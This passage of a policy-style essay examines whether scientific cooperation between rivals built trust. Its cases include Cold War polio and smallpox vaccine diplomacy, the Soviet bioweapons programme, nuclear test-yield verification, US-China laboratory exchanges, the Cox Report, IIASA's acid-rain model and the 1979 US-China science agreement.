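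All three companies deny the allegations, and MGI says it will challenge the listing, according to the Chinese state media report *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting* (Ma, 2026). BGI has long said that it is privately owned and has no access to Americans' genetic data. China's commerce ministry called the ban "political manipulation" (*US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*, WGAU, 2026).

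Such listings can be reversed. In November 2026 the Pentagon removed the drug manufacturer WuXi AppTec from its list after a court blocked the designation (Barrie, 2026, *Pentagon drops WuXi AppTec from Chinese military company list*). BGI's position is worse because the White House budget office must publish its own list of companies of concern by December 2026, and Goodwin expects that list to include the biotechnology companies the Pentagon has named.

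## Polio vaccine, smallpox eradication and the Soviet weapons programme

The Cold War vaccine campaigns are a better test of joint science between rivals than the Human Genome Project, because the United States and the Soviet Union were open enemies and each contributed something the other lacked. But some Soviet scientists were turning smallpox into a weapon while Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate it.

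### An American vaccine for Soviet children

From 1955, American children received Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which contains killed virus. Albert Sabin, a virologist at the University of Cincinnati, was working on a rival made from weakened live virus. People could swallow it instead of having an injection, and vaccinated children could pass the weakened virus on, protecting others. Sabin needed to test it on millions of people, but he could not find enough in the United States because so many had already had Salk's vaccine. Meanwhile, polio was spreading in the Soviet Union. Stalin's government had denied the problem, but his successors looked abroad for help.

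In January 1956 three Soviet virologists toured American laboratories. One was Mikhail Chumakov, who ran a new polio institute in Moscow. Distillations' *Political Ills* (2016) recounts that the American authorities made the visitors travel by train for security reasons, and that the FBI interrogated Albert Sabin twice before he visited the Soviet Union that June. Sabin and Chumakov became friends. The State Department then let Sabin send virus samples to Moscow, although the Defense Department warned that they could be used to make biological weapons.

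*Sabin Saves the Day* (Vargha, 2018) describes how the trials grew. Anatoli Smorodintsev in Leningrad started with 67 children in 1957 and reached 20,000 the next year. Chumakov asked for as much vaccine as Sabin could spare and received enough for 300,000 children. By the end of 1959, Soviet teams had vaccinated more than 15 million people. That December, the health minister ordered them to vaccinate everyone aged two months to 20 years, about 77 million people, by the following July.

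Health officials had at first refused to allow a large trial. In Scientific American's *Revealed*, Chumakov's son says his father picked up a Kremlin telephone he had no right to use and got verbal permission from Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the party leadership. This is a family story, but it fits how quickly the trial expanded.

American scientists doubted the Soviet results partly for political reasons and partly because the Soviet teams had used no placebos or control groups, so nobody could say how many children would have caught polio without the vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO) sent Dorothy Horstmann, a polio specialist at Yale, to Poland, Czechoslovakia and several Soviet republics between August and October 1959. She judged the vaccine safe and saw no reason to doubt the Soviet monitoring of cases, but she could not say how well the vaccine worked, because many of the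 children had already received Salk's vaccine and too little time had passed.

Later accounts disagree about what Horstmann, the WHO's representative, found. Hotez (2017), in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, writes that she confirmed that the vaccine prevented polio, while Distillations calls her report "rather noncommittal". Vargha, who quotes from the report, supports the more cautious reading. Horstmann depended on Soviet health officials' records, unlike the British physicists who brought their own laser to check the T-3 tokamak in 1969. At a conference in Washington after her visit, an American scientist still openly questioned whether the Soviet data were reliable.

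Some Soviet scientists were just as suspicious. Domokos Boda, a Hungarian paediatrician sent to Moscow to advise his government, met virologists there who pointed out that the Americans had not tried the vaccine on their own population. Some thought it was a plot to kill millions of Soviet children. Boda recommended the vaccine anyway and kept quiet about what he had heard.

Both sides got what they wanted. Sabin got a trial on a scale he thought impossible anywhere else, and the United States fully licensed his vaccine in 1962. The Soviet Union got a cheap way to protect its children, and governments across Eastern Europe presented the results as proof that socialist medicine was superior.

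There is less evidence that the exchange reduced the danger the two countries posed to each other. The thaw after Stalin's death made the exchange possible, but the exchange did not stop relations from worsening again. 73 foreign scientists attended a polio conference in Moscow in May 1960, the same month that the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed. The Cuban missile crisis came in 1962, the same year as the American licence. Neither Sabin nor Chumakov is known to have played a part in the hotline or the test-ban treaty that followed in 1963.

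### The smallpox campaign

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the WHO's annual assembly to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease by 1936 but still had hundreds of cases a year from abroad. According to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*, Zhdanov reasoned that a worldwide campaign would cost less than vaccinating every country's population for ever. He offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

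The United States was backing a malaria campaign in which the Soviets had no role, and it showed little interest in eradicating smallpox. For several years the smallpox programme had one medical officer in Geneva, four field staff and a budget of no more than $200,000 a year. Lyndon Johnson changed the American position in 1965, when the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. Even then, the State Department was reluctant to be seen cooperating with Moscow. It told its delegates to support a smallpox budget without openly supporting eradication, according to Distillations.

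Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, took charge of the expanded programme. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* notes that the WHO's director-general reportedly wanted an American in the post so that Americans would be blamed for the failure he expected. Soviet officials objected at first because the campaign had been their idea. Dmitry Venediktov, who led their delegation, later told Henderson that they had checked him out and found him honest.

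The Soviet Union donated nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses used. The United States paid $25 million of the programme's $98 million cost directly, and more through its contributions to the WHO. When some Soviet vaccine turned out to be substandard, Henderson raised it privately to avoid embarrassing his suppliers. His teams also found that they did not have to vaccinate everyone, so they looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people living around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

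*Smallpox Eradication*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, offers the campaign as a model for the United States and China. It attributes the success to the WHO, to a goal that suited each government's interests, and to health experts' freedom from politics. Manela broadly agrees, and adds that the WHO could take credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. But the brief does not mention the Soviet smallpox weapon. The experts were free from politics because their leaders paid little attention to the programme after approving it, and officials in that position could run a vaccination campaign without having any influence on arms policy.

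### A weapon made from the same disease

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in the 1920s. Richard Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in 1969, and in April 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling them. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says the Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its programme at that time. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose laboratories included Vector, a virus institute in Siberia. Meanwhile, Moscow was accusing the United States of using biological weapons around the world. Milton Leitenberg, co-author of the standard history of the Soviet programme, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that all of these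 accusations were fabricated.

Nobody now seriously disputes that the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention. Two senior Biopreparat scientists defected, British and American experts visited some of its laboratories in 1991, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The evidence about smallpox comes from fewer people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected, said the programme had made tons of weaponised virus, a claim repeated in *The Role of Brincidofovir in Preparation for a Potential Smallpox Outbreak*. Specialists generally accept that the weapon existed, but the evidence for the quantity is largely his testimony. Western experts never got into the defence ministry's own biological sites. In 1999 *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, still listed the work at those sites and the fate of the seed cultures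 as open questions.

Accounts differ on whether the weapon ever infected anyone. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Kazakhstan, and three of them died. The Soviet government did not report the outbreak to the WHO, although it was helping the WHO find every remaining case in the world. Thirty years later Pyotr Burgasov, a retired general and former chief public health officer, said that a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea had caused the outbreak. The original Soviet investigation had concluded that the first patient, a young scientist on a research ship, caught the disease on shore. Two American specialists, Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover, discuss the case in a commentary in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*. They call it "unquestionable" that the Soviet programme developed smallpox as a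 weapon, but they want more investigation before anyone settles on a source for the outbreak.

### Why vaccination revealed nothing

Henderson's staff at the WHO saw a good deal of Soviet virology. They helped to set quality controls for the vaccine and vetted Soviet candidates for jobs, and a Moscow institute and an American laboratory in Atlanta shared the work of analysing field samples. None of this gave them access to the weapons programme. Smallpox vaccine contains a different, much milder virus, so a factory can make it without handling smallpox. The staff had no right to enter a closed military institute, and no reason to ask as part of their work. They could check the quality of the doses and the number of cases, but both would have been the same whether or not the weapon existed.

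Some of the same people may have worked on both the eradication campaign and the weapons programme. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the weapons programme, wrote in his memoirs that Zhdanov, the campaign's founder, chaired the scientific council that guided the programme's expansion in the 1970s. By Alibek's account, the strain that the military preferred came from India, where Soviet doctors were helping with eradication. Both accounts are recollections of former insiders, and Alibek's is particularly hard to confirm. If they are right, Zhdanov knew about the weapons and the campaign helped to supply them.

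The Soviet vaccine donations were not a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because a Soviet government with a secret smallpox weapon had as much reason to donate as one without. Eradication also made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone.

The campaign did lead to one form of cooperation on risk. Dozens of laboratories held smallpox virus in the 1970s, and the WHO persuaded them to destroy it or hand it over until only two declared collections remained, one American and one Soviet. Sandakhchiev, in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, recalled "great pressure" to destroy these too, as a way of building confidence between the superpowers. He had a stake in the matter, since he directed Vector, which now holds the Russian collection. Neither government has destroyed its stock, and WHO teams still visit both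 collections to check their safety.

Cooperation did carry over here, as the same organisation and many of the same specialists went from eradicating smallpox to managing the danger from the remaining virus. But the arrangement covers only the laboratories that governments declare, so while it could reduce the risk of an accidental release, it could not have exposed a hidden stockpile.

### A convention without inspectors

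Unlike the missile treaty of 1987, the Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted these terms partly because it had already decided that biological weapons had little military use.

The Soviet programme was already half a century old by then, so the lack of verification did not cause it. But it let the Soviet government sign the convention while giving up almost nothing, and gain the reputation of a state that had renounced such weapons. It also left Soviet leaders unable to check on the Americans. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author, Raymond Zilinskas, concluded that American intelligence had spread false stories of a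 secret American programme after 1969. Soviet officials apparently believed the stories, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas say the deception "may have led" to the expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme. If so, inspections in both countries might have removed one of the motives for that expansion.

Inspectors would have had a difficult job, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much of the same equipment. Ordinary contact between doctors was no substitute for inspections, and professional courtesy helped Soviet officials mislead American scientists about an anthrax leak. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 Burgasov and other Soviet doctors toured the United States with case histories to support the story. Several American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew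 Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city and showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the plant.

### Ceasefires for vaccination

Warring sides have briefly paused their fighting for health campaigns. In El Salvador in 1985, UNICEF and the Catholic Church arranged for the government and the guerrillas to stop fighting on three separate days so that health workers could vaccinate about 250,000 children against polio and other diseases. The two sides repeated these "days of tranquillity" each year until the civil war ended in 1992. The global polio campaign, which the WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International and the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched in 1988, has relied on similar arrangements in other wars.

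The pauses have done much less to bring about wider agreements. El Salvador's peace came seven years after the first of them, following a military stalemate, the end of the Cold War and mediation by the United Nations. Keeping a small promise every year may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the other changes. In 1995 Jimmy Carter negotiated a ceasefire of several months in Sudan for work against the parasitic disease Guinea worm and other illnesses, but the civil war continued for another decade. Israel and Hamas observed local pauses in September 2024 while health workers vaccinated more than half a million children in Gaza against polio. The truce of January 2025 came out of separate negotiations over hostages and prisoners.

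Armed groups can agree to such pauses because they are short and give neither side a military advantage. These are also reasons to expect the pauses to have little effect after they end.

### The CIA's false vaccination drive

In early 2011 the CIA used a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad. The agency hoped to obtain DNA from children in the house where it believed Osama bin Laden was hiding. Pakistanis learned of the operation that July, two months after American forces killed him. The Taliban used the operation to argue that vaccinators were spies, and in 2012 their commanders banned polio vaccination in parts of the north-west. That December gunmen killed nine people working on a polio campaign, and attacks on vaccinators have continued since.

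*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measured how the disclosure affected vaccination. It compared children of different ages in districts with more and less support for Islamist groups, on the assumption that the Taliban's message would have more influence where that support was strong. After the disclosure, vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with very high support relative to those with very low support. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national vaccine shortage. The figures therefore measure a gap between districts, not the overall fall across Pakistan.

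Pakistan's polio cases rose from 58 in 2012 to 306 in 2014, though the Taliban's ban and the fighting in the north-west also kept vaccinators away. In 2014, after vaccinators with no connection to the CIA had suffered the consequences of its operation for three years, the White House said that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover.

### Polio in 2026

The polio campaign originally aimed to eradicate the disease by 2000. According to CSIS, it has cost more than $18 billion and cases have fallen by 99.9%, but the wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (Herriman, 2026) reports 52 cases in 2025, 31 of them in Pakistan. In 2026, Afghanistan had 42 cases by 23 October, twice its total for all of 2025, according to *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (Xinhua, 2026). Afghan officials blamed the increase on the mass return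 of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had confirmed only six cases by early October (*Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*, Xinhua, 2026). *World Polio Day 2026* (The Sentinel, 2026) gives the worldwide total as 48. These counts exclude cases caused by weakened vaccine virus that has regained its strength, a rare drawback of Sabin's method.

The campaign cut its 2026 budget by about 40%. Donors pledged $1.9 billion in December 2025, but it was still some $440 million short of what it needed up to 2029. The United States had long been its largest government donor, and the CDC was one of its founders. In January 2026 the United States' withdrawal took effect from the WHO, the organisation that had allowed it to share the credit for eradicating smallpox with the Soviet Union. China is still a member.

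## Scientists who worked together on the danger itself

The doctors who eradicated smallpox had no reason to look for the Soviet weapon made from it, but seismologists who measure underground nuclear explosions study exactly what a test-ban treaty limits. Projects that began with a danger are a useful comparison for the megaprojects because they show how far rivals can get without first working together on a harmless project.

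### A dispute over kilotons

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, though both governments said they were keeping to it from 1976. Between 1981 and 1990 American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

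Nobody doubted that seismometers could detect explosions this large from abroad. The dispute was about whether they could measure the size. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain the method. Seismologists take the height of the first waves to arrive, average the readings from many stations, and obtain a magnitude, *M*. They then work out the yield in kilotons, *q*, from the formula

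*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction,

where *A* and *B* are constants derived from past tests. The American constants came mainly from Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, absorbs far less, so the same bomb sends out a stronger signal there. Without a large enough correction, Soviet tests look bigger than they are.

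American scientists had known about this problem since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula estimated it at 300 kilotons. In 1977 the US Air Force's reviewers accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but they chose one about half as large as the data suggested so that they would never underestimate a Soviet bomb. As a result, tests close to the limit kept appearing to exceed it. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued that neglecting geology had led to false charges of cheating.

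Officials also misused the margin of error. The government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring above 600, so a country that cheated could not count on a low reading.

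Combining measurements from three independent kinds of seismic wave, each accurate to a factor of two, could reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5 (2^(1/√3)). But averaging cannot fix a wrong bias correction, which shifts all the readings in the same direction. To fix the correction, the Americans needed seismometers in the Soviet Union or a Soviet explosion of known size, and either would require Moscow's permission.

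### Three stations in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same, but Ronald Reagan declined. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project aimed to show that verification "is not an obstacle" to a moratorium or a ban. Evgeny Velikhov, the fusion scientist who advised Gorbachev, was the project's main supporter in Moscow.

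Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that seismologists from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July. The seismologists brought their own instruments, as had the British physicists who measured the T-3 plasma. They had no nuclear explosions to record while the Soviet moratorium lasted, but earthquakes and background noise also show how well the local rock carries seismic waves. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the stations were moved under a new agreement.

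The American government was less welcoming. It would not let Soviet scientists visit the equipment in Nevada because they did not represent their government, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 official stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing. The White House rejected the idea, while a Pentagon official complained that seismologists had "no hard data" from there. In April 1988 IRIS, a consortium of American universities, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy, with the US Geological Survey as a partner. By 1993 IRIS had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union.

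### Measuring each other's bombs

The Reagan administration preferred to measure yield with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast it shortens. Engineers use this to work out the shock wave's speed and then the yield. The host has to cooperate closely, because a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb changes the result by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

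The two governments tried this out in the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The Nevada result was embarrassing because CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had given the planned figure of 140. American officials replied, probably correctly, that the test had been within the limit. CORRTEX had a 30% margin of error, so, like seismometers, it would sometimes show a violation where there was none.

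The Americans could use the Kazakh explosion, a Soviet test of known size, to correct their formula. The Soviet government also gave them the yields of five earlier tests. The US government refused to publish these figures, but in 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded four of those explosions, and its measurements agreed with the published yields to within 30%, the accuracy that American officials claimed for CORRTEX.

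This largely settled the dispute over cheating. In February 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, with new rules that let each side measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons on site. American teams never used that right in the Soviet Union, which carried out its last test in October 1990, weeks before the treaty came into force.

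### The Russian weapons laboratories

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American and Russian governments feared that someone would steal plutonium or a warhead from Russia's impoverished nuclear complex. Their weapons scientists began visiting each other in 1992, and from 1994 they worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. A separate Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which ran until 2005, covered how to prevent accidents and theft and how to verify that a country had dismantled its warheads.

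To protect secrets, the two sides agreed in advance what they could discuss, and shared procedures and general techniques instead of designs. Verifying dismantlement was harder, because the radiation readings that confirm a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon could also reveal how the weapon works. The laboratories addressed this with an "information barrier", a closed system in which a computer analyses the measurement and shows the inspector only a red or green light. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, demonstrated one to Russian specialists in 2000. Inspectors of AI systems would face a similar problem, since their checks could also reveal secrets.

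Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, helped start the exchanges with both Russia and China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he calls scientific research "always the best place to start" in building trust. In his experience, joint work with the Russians on basic science led to cooperation on more sensitive subjects. The order of events is consistent with this, since the laboratories were doing experiments on very strong magnetic fields before most of the security work began.

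But Russia needed money in the 1990s, the United States was paying, and neither country wanted a third party to get a stolen bomb. Goodwill among physicists probably sped up the work, but the two governments would very likely have guarded the plutonium without it. At the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had ruined relations, Russia stopped most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security.

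### From Copenhagen to Mianyang

China offers better evidence that research in ordinary physics can lead to work on a danger. In 1964 Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai and the American Ray Nix were young researchers in the same nuclear-physics group in Copenhagen. Nix later worked at Los Alamos, which Yang visited with a Chinese scientific delegation in 1978. Over the next decade, Yang introduced the laboratory's leaders to China's weapons scientists. The physicist Sun Zuxun spent a year at the Los Alamos particle accelerator in the early 1980s. He then led a group of scientists, trained partly in the United States, who laid the foundation for China's system for keeping track of nuclear material.

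Here some people went from a shared-benefit physics project to work on safeguards, a kind of evidence that is missing for CERN and ITER. But Yang's Chinese obituary, published in 2022, revealed that he had close ties to the founders of the bomb programme and had worked at its test site, so he was less of an outsider than he had seemed. The Chinese government may already have wanted contact with Los Alamos and used physics as a respectable way to get it.

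In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to the weapons laboratory at Mianyang, in Sichuan. He found the hosts candid and much like his own staff. He learned only later that they had exploded a nuclear device at their desert test site that same week.

By then, an official exchange with China was under way. Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) dates it from a July 1994 letter of request by Robert Einhorn of the State Department. Hecker objects that the letter merely authorised what scientists had been building for more than a decade. But officials also decided what the programme covered. The Chinese had suggested subjects such as lasers, shock waves and computational physics. The State Department limited the initial work to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. A group from six American agencies supervised every contact.

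Joint projects on protecting nuclear material, verifying treaties and controlling exports started in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine technologies into one system for guarding nuclear material. In 1996, before any of these projects began, China had signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, so the projects cannot explain why it signed.

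### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that Beijing had details of American warheads, including the submarine-launched W88. Three years later the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate transfers of missile technology by satellite companies, and it extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the Cox Report of May 1999 stated that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) recounts that the report also accused China of using the scientific exchanges to obtain secrets.

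The committee was largely right that China had spied, though China denied all spying. A panel of specialists under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

The charge against the exchange was much weaker, and nobody has shown that the exchange leaked a warhead secret. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues published a critique, *The Cox Committee Report*, from Stanford University in December 1999. One contributor, Marco Di Capua, maintains in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that the exchange had elaborate controls from the beginning. Suspicion had meanwhile fallen on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, who spent months in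 solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to China, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

Jeremiah's panel had advised against ending scientific contacts. American officials discouraged them anyway, and Beijing cut off contact with the laboratories. By 2004 some officials on both sides wanted to start again, but General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's weapons research, insisted that Washington first state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The exchange between the weapons laboratories never resumed.

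China's civilian nuclear institutes did resume work with the Americans. They secured radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a joint plan led to a nuclear-security training centre that opened in Beijing in 2016. Protecting material from terrorists was easier to defend in Beijing and Washington than contact between weapons designers.

Hecker also thinks Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in what they had built, and China later reorganised its own weapons laboratory along similar lines. No classification rule would have stopped this kind of leak. He still considers the exchange worthwhile, because when it ended the United States lost one of its few ways to see inside China's weapons complex, and China's arsenal has since grown to perhaps 600 warheads.

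### Acid rain and a neutral institute

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) may be a real example of cooperation carrying over from one problem to another, because it began with shared problems such as energy and water. President Lyndon Johnson proposed an East-West research institute in 1966, and scientific bodies from 12 countries founded it in October 1972. It settled at Laxenburg, outside Vienna. Brooks and McDonald (1997), in a sympathetic history, explain that its members were academies and similar bodies rather than governments. East and West Germany could therefore both take part without recognising each other.

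In the 1960s Scandinavian scientists found that sulphur from foreign power stations was killing their fish and forests. European governments, including the Soviet one, signed a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979. In a 1985 protocol, 21 countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. The percentage was the same for every country, regardless of how much damage each tonne of its sulphur did.

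In 1983 IIASA started work on RAINS, a computer model that could support a more precise agreement. It took each government's energy forecasts and calculated the resulting emissions and the cost of reducing them. It used figures from a European monitoring programme to map where each country's sulphur would land, in squares 150 kilometres wide, and estimated the harm to soils, lakes and forests. Negotiators could try out a policy to see its effects, or set a target and use the model to find the cheapest cuts that would meet it.

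In 1991 European countries were planning to spend about 12 billion German marks a year on pollution cuts. According to RAINS, spending the same money wherever it reduced sulphur most cheaply would lower the worst pollution in Central Europe by roughly another 40%. The 1994 sulphur protocol took this approach and gave countries different targets. It relied on "critical loads", which AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines as the highest yearly deposits unlikely to harm ecosystems in the long run.

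The institute's past helped in some ways, because it had members on both sides and ten years' practice in getting their scientists to work together. Its governing council had also become bolder. In 1974 the council rejected a workshop on the law of the sea as too "political", but twenty years later it supported research for international negotiations almost routinely.

Other evidence suggests that this history made only a modest difference. The convention grew out of diplomacy between Norway and the Soviet Union, and came four years before the acid-rain project. IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* is therefore wrong to list it among the agreements negotiated on the basis of RAINS. Britain, France and West Germany had been among the main opponents of an agreement, so the dispute did not follow Cold War lines. By 1994 the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the Cold War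 rivalry was over.

Rindzevičiūtė (2016), in *The Power of Systems*, found in IIASA's archives that the project leaders, Eliodoro Runca and then Leen Hordijk, had to recruit ministries and scientists one by one, so old goodwill did not bring partners in by itself. Other computer models also showed that equal percentage cuts wasted money. IIASA's neutrality probably made its model easier for everybody to accept, but it is difficult to argue that Europe would have had no such protocol without that model. The protocol's effect is also uncertain. Brooks and McDonald quote the political scientist Jørgen Wettestad, who thought much of the reduction in emissions had come before the rules became strict.

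RAINS also avoided the hardest part of risk cooperation, which is checking what governments keep secret. Much of the Soviet Union's environmental data was secret, partly for military reasons, and Moscow released figures on cross-border pollution through a centre it controlled. IIASA promised not to collect competing data, and its reviewers took governments' reports on trust. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes the institute as a model for joint research on AI safety, and points out that espionage was never a major problem there because the work was not secret. That is a good reason to copy the institute for research that both sides are willing to publish, but its experience doesn't show how to inspect work they conceal.

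A smaller case shows a clearer link between neutral science and work on a danger. In 1978 the Soviet climate modeller Vladimir Aleksandrov spent eight months in the United States under a 1972 environmental agreement. His hosts in Colorado ignored instructions to keep him away from their computer. In 1983 he joined an American study of "nuclear winter", the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. The astronomer Carl Sagan had proposed inviting Soviet scientists, and Aleksandrov already knew some of the Americans involved. His colleagues in Moscow ran their own simulations. Rindzevičiūtė traces that cooperation to his first visit. The cooperation gave scientists in both countries a shared picture of the danger, but it did not lead directly to an agreement between their governments.

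### Leaders' choices and experts' tools

Sceptics can explain all of these cases by what political leaders wanted. The Soviet Academy could not, on its own authority, have let foreigners set up instruments near a nuclear test site. *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), a decision of the Soviet leadership, endorses the scientists' agreement on the basis of a memo from the foreign minister, the defence minister and others. The decision is dated 9 July, the day the Americans set up their first station. The Clinton administration approved the Chinese exchange, and a congressional investigation ended it. The acid-rain convention suited a Soviet government that wanted to look cooperative after the Helsinki conference of 1975.

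van der Vink and Paine take a similar view of the test-ban dispute. They argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the problems of verification because they wanted to go on testing. CORRTEX suited that purpose, since it works only at a test announced in advance and is no use for catching secret ones. The two men had an interest in the matter, as van der Vink worked for IRIS and Paine for the NRDC. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a test ban, said much the same in 1988. He wrote that officials who hoped to slow further limits regarded the method's limitations "as virtues".

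In a 2018 Russian account, Amramina and Pilipenko give the scientists far more credit, saying that the seismic project restarted stalled negotiations and achieved what politicians could not. That goes too far, because the American government continued to oppose a full ban long after the stations started running.

The better defence of the experts is that leaders can only choose among arrangements that somebody knows how to carry out. In 1963 the superpowers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, largely because they could not agree on how to check for underground tests. In 1985 European governments settled for equal cuts in sulphur because they had no accepted way to calculate better ones. Once RAINS and the maps of critical loads were available, they agreed on cuts that differed by country. It became much harder to accuse the Soviet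 Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit after Americans had measured an explosion at Semipalatinsk themselves.

These tools did not depend on either side thinking well of the other, but they could not make an unwilling government join a treaty. In 1979 the United States proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets accepted. The Americans then withdrew the offer because of the export controls they had imposed over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The U.S. Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests in October 1999, five months after the Cox Report. The monitoring network built for that treaty detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, an explosion of less than one kiloton, but the treaty has never come into force.

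## Science and climate agreements between the United States and China

The exchanges between weapons laboratories were a small part of the scientific ties between the United States and China. Most of those ties developed under a science and technology agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed on 31 January 1979, weeks after their governments established diplomatic relations. Under the agreement, Americans and Chinese worked together on clean energy before the joint climate announcement of 2014, and on infectious disease before COVID-19. If joint science ever helped the two countries handle a shared danger, there should be evidence of it in one of these cases.

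### What the 1979 agreement enabled

The agreement has only eleven articles and provides no money. Its text, in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange* (1979), lists fields such as agriculture, energy, space and health, and commits both governments to encouraging contacts between universities as well as agencies. Agencies then negotiated the details. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) estimates that they concluded about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from farming to nuclear fusion.

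Before the agreement, relations between the United States and China had already begun to improve, and the two countries shared an enemy in the Soviet Union. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreement was part of an American strategy to counter the Soviet Union by building ties with China. At around the same time, China let the United States set up stations in Xinjiang to monitor Soviet missile tests. The two countries were close to being allies then, so the early years of the agreement are weak evidence of how rivals behave.

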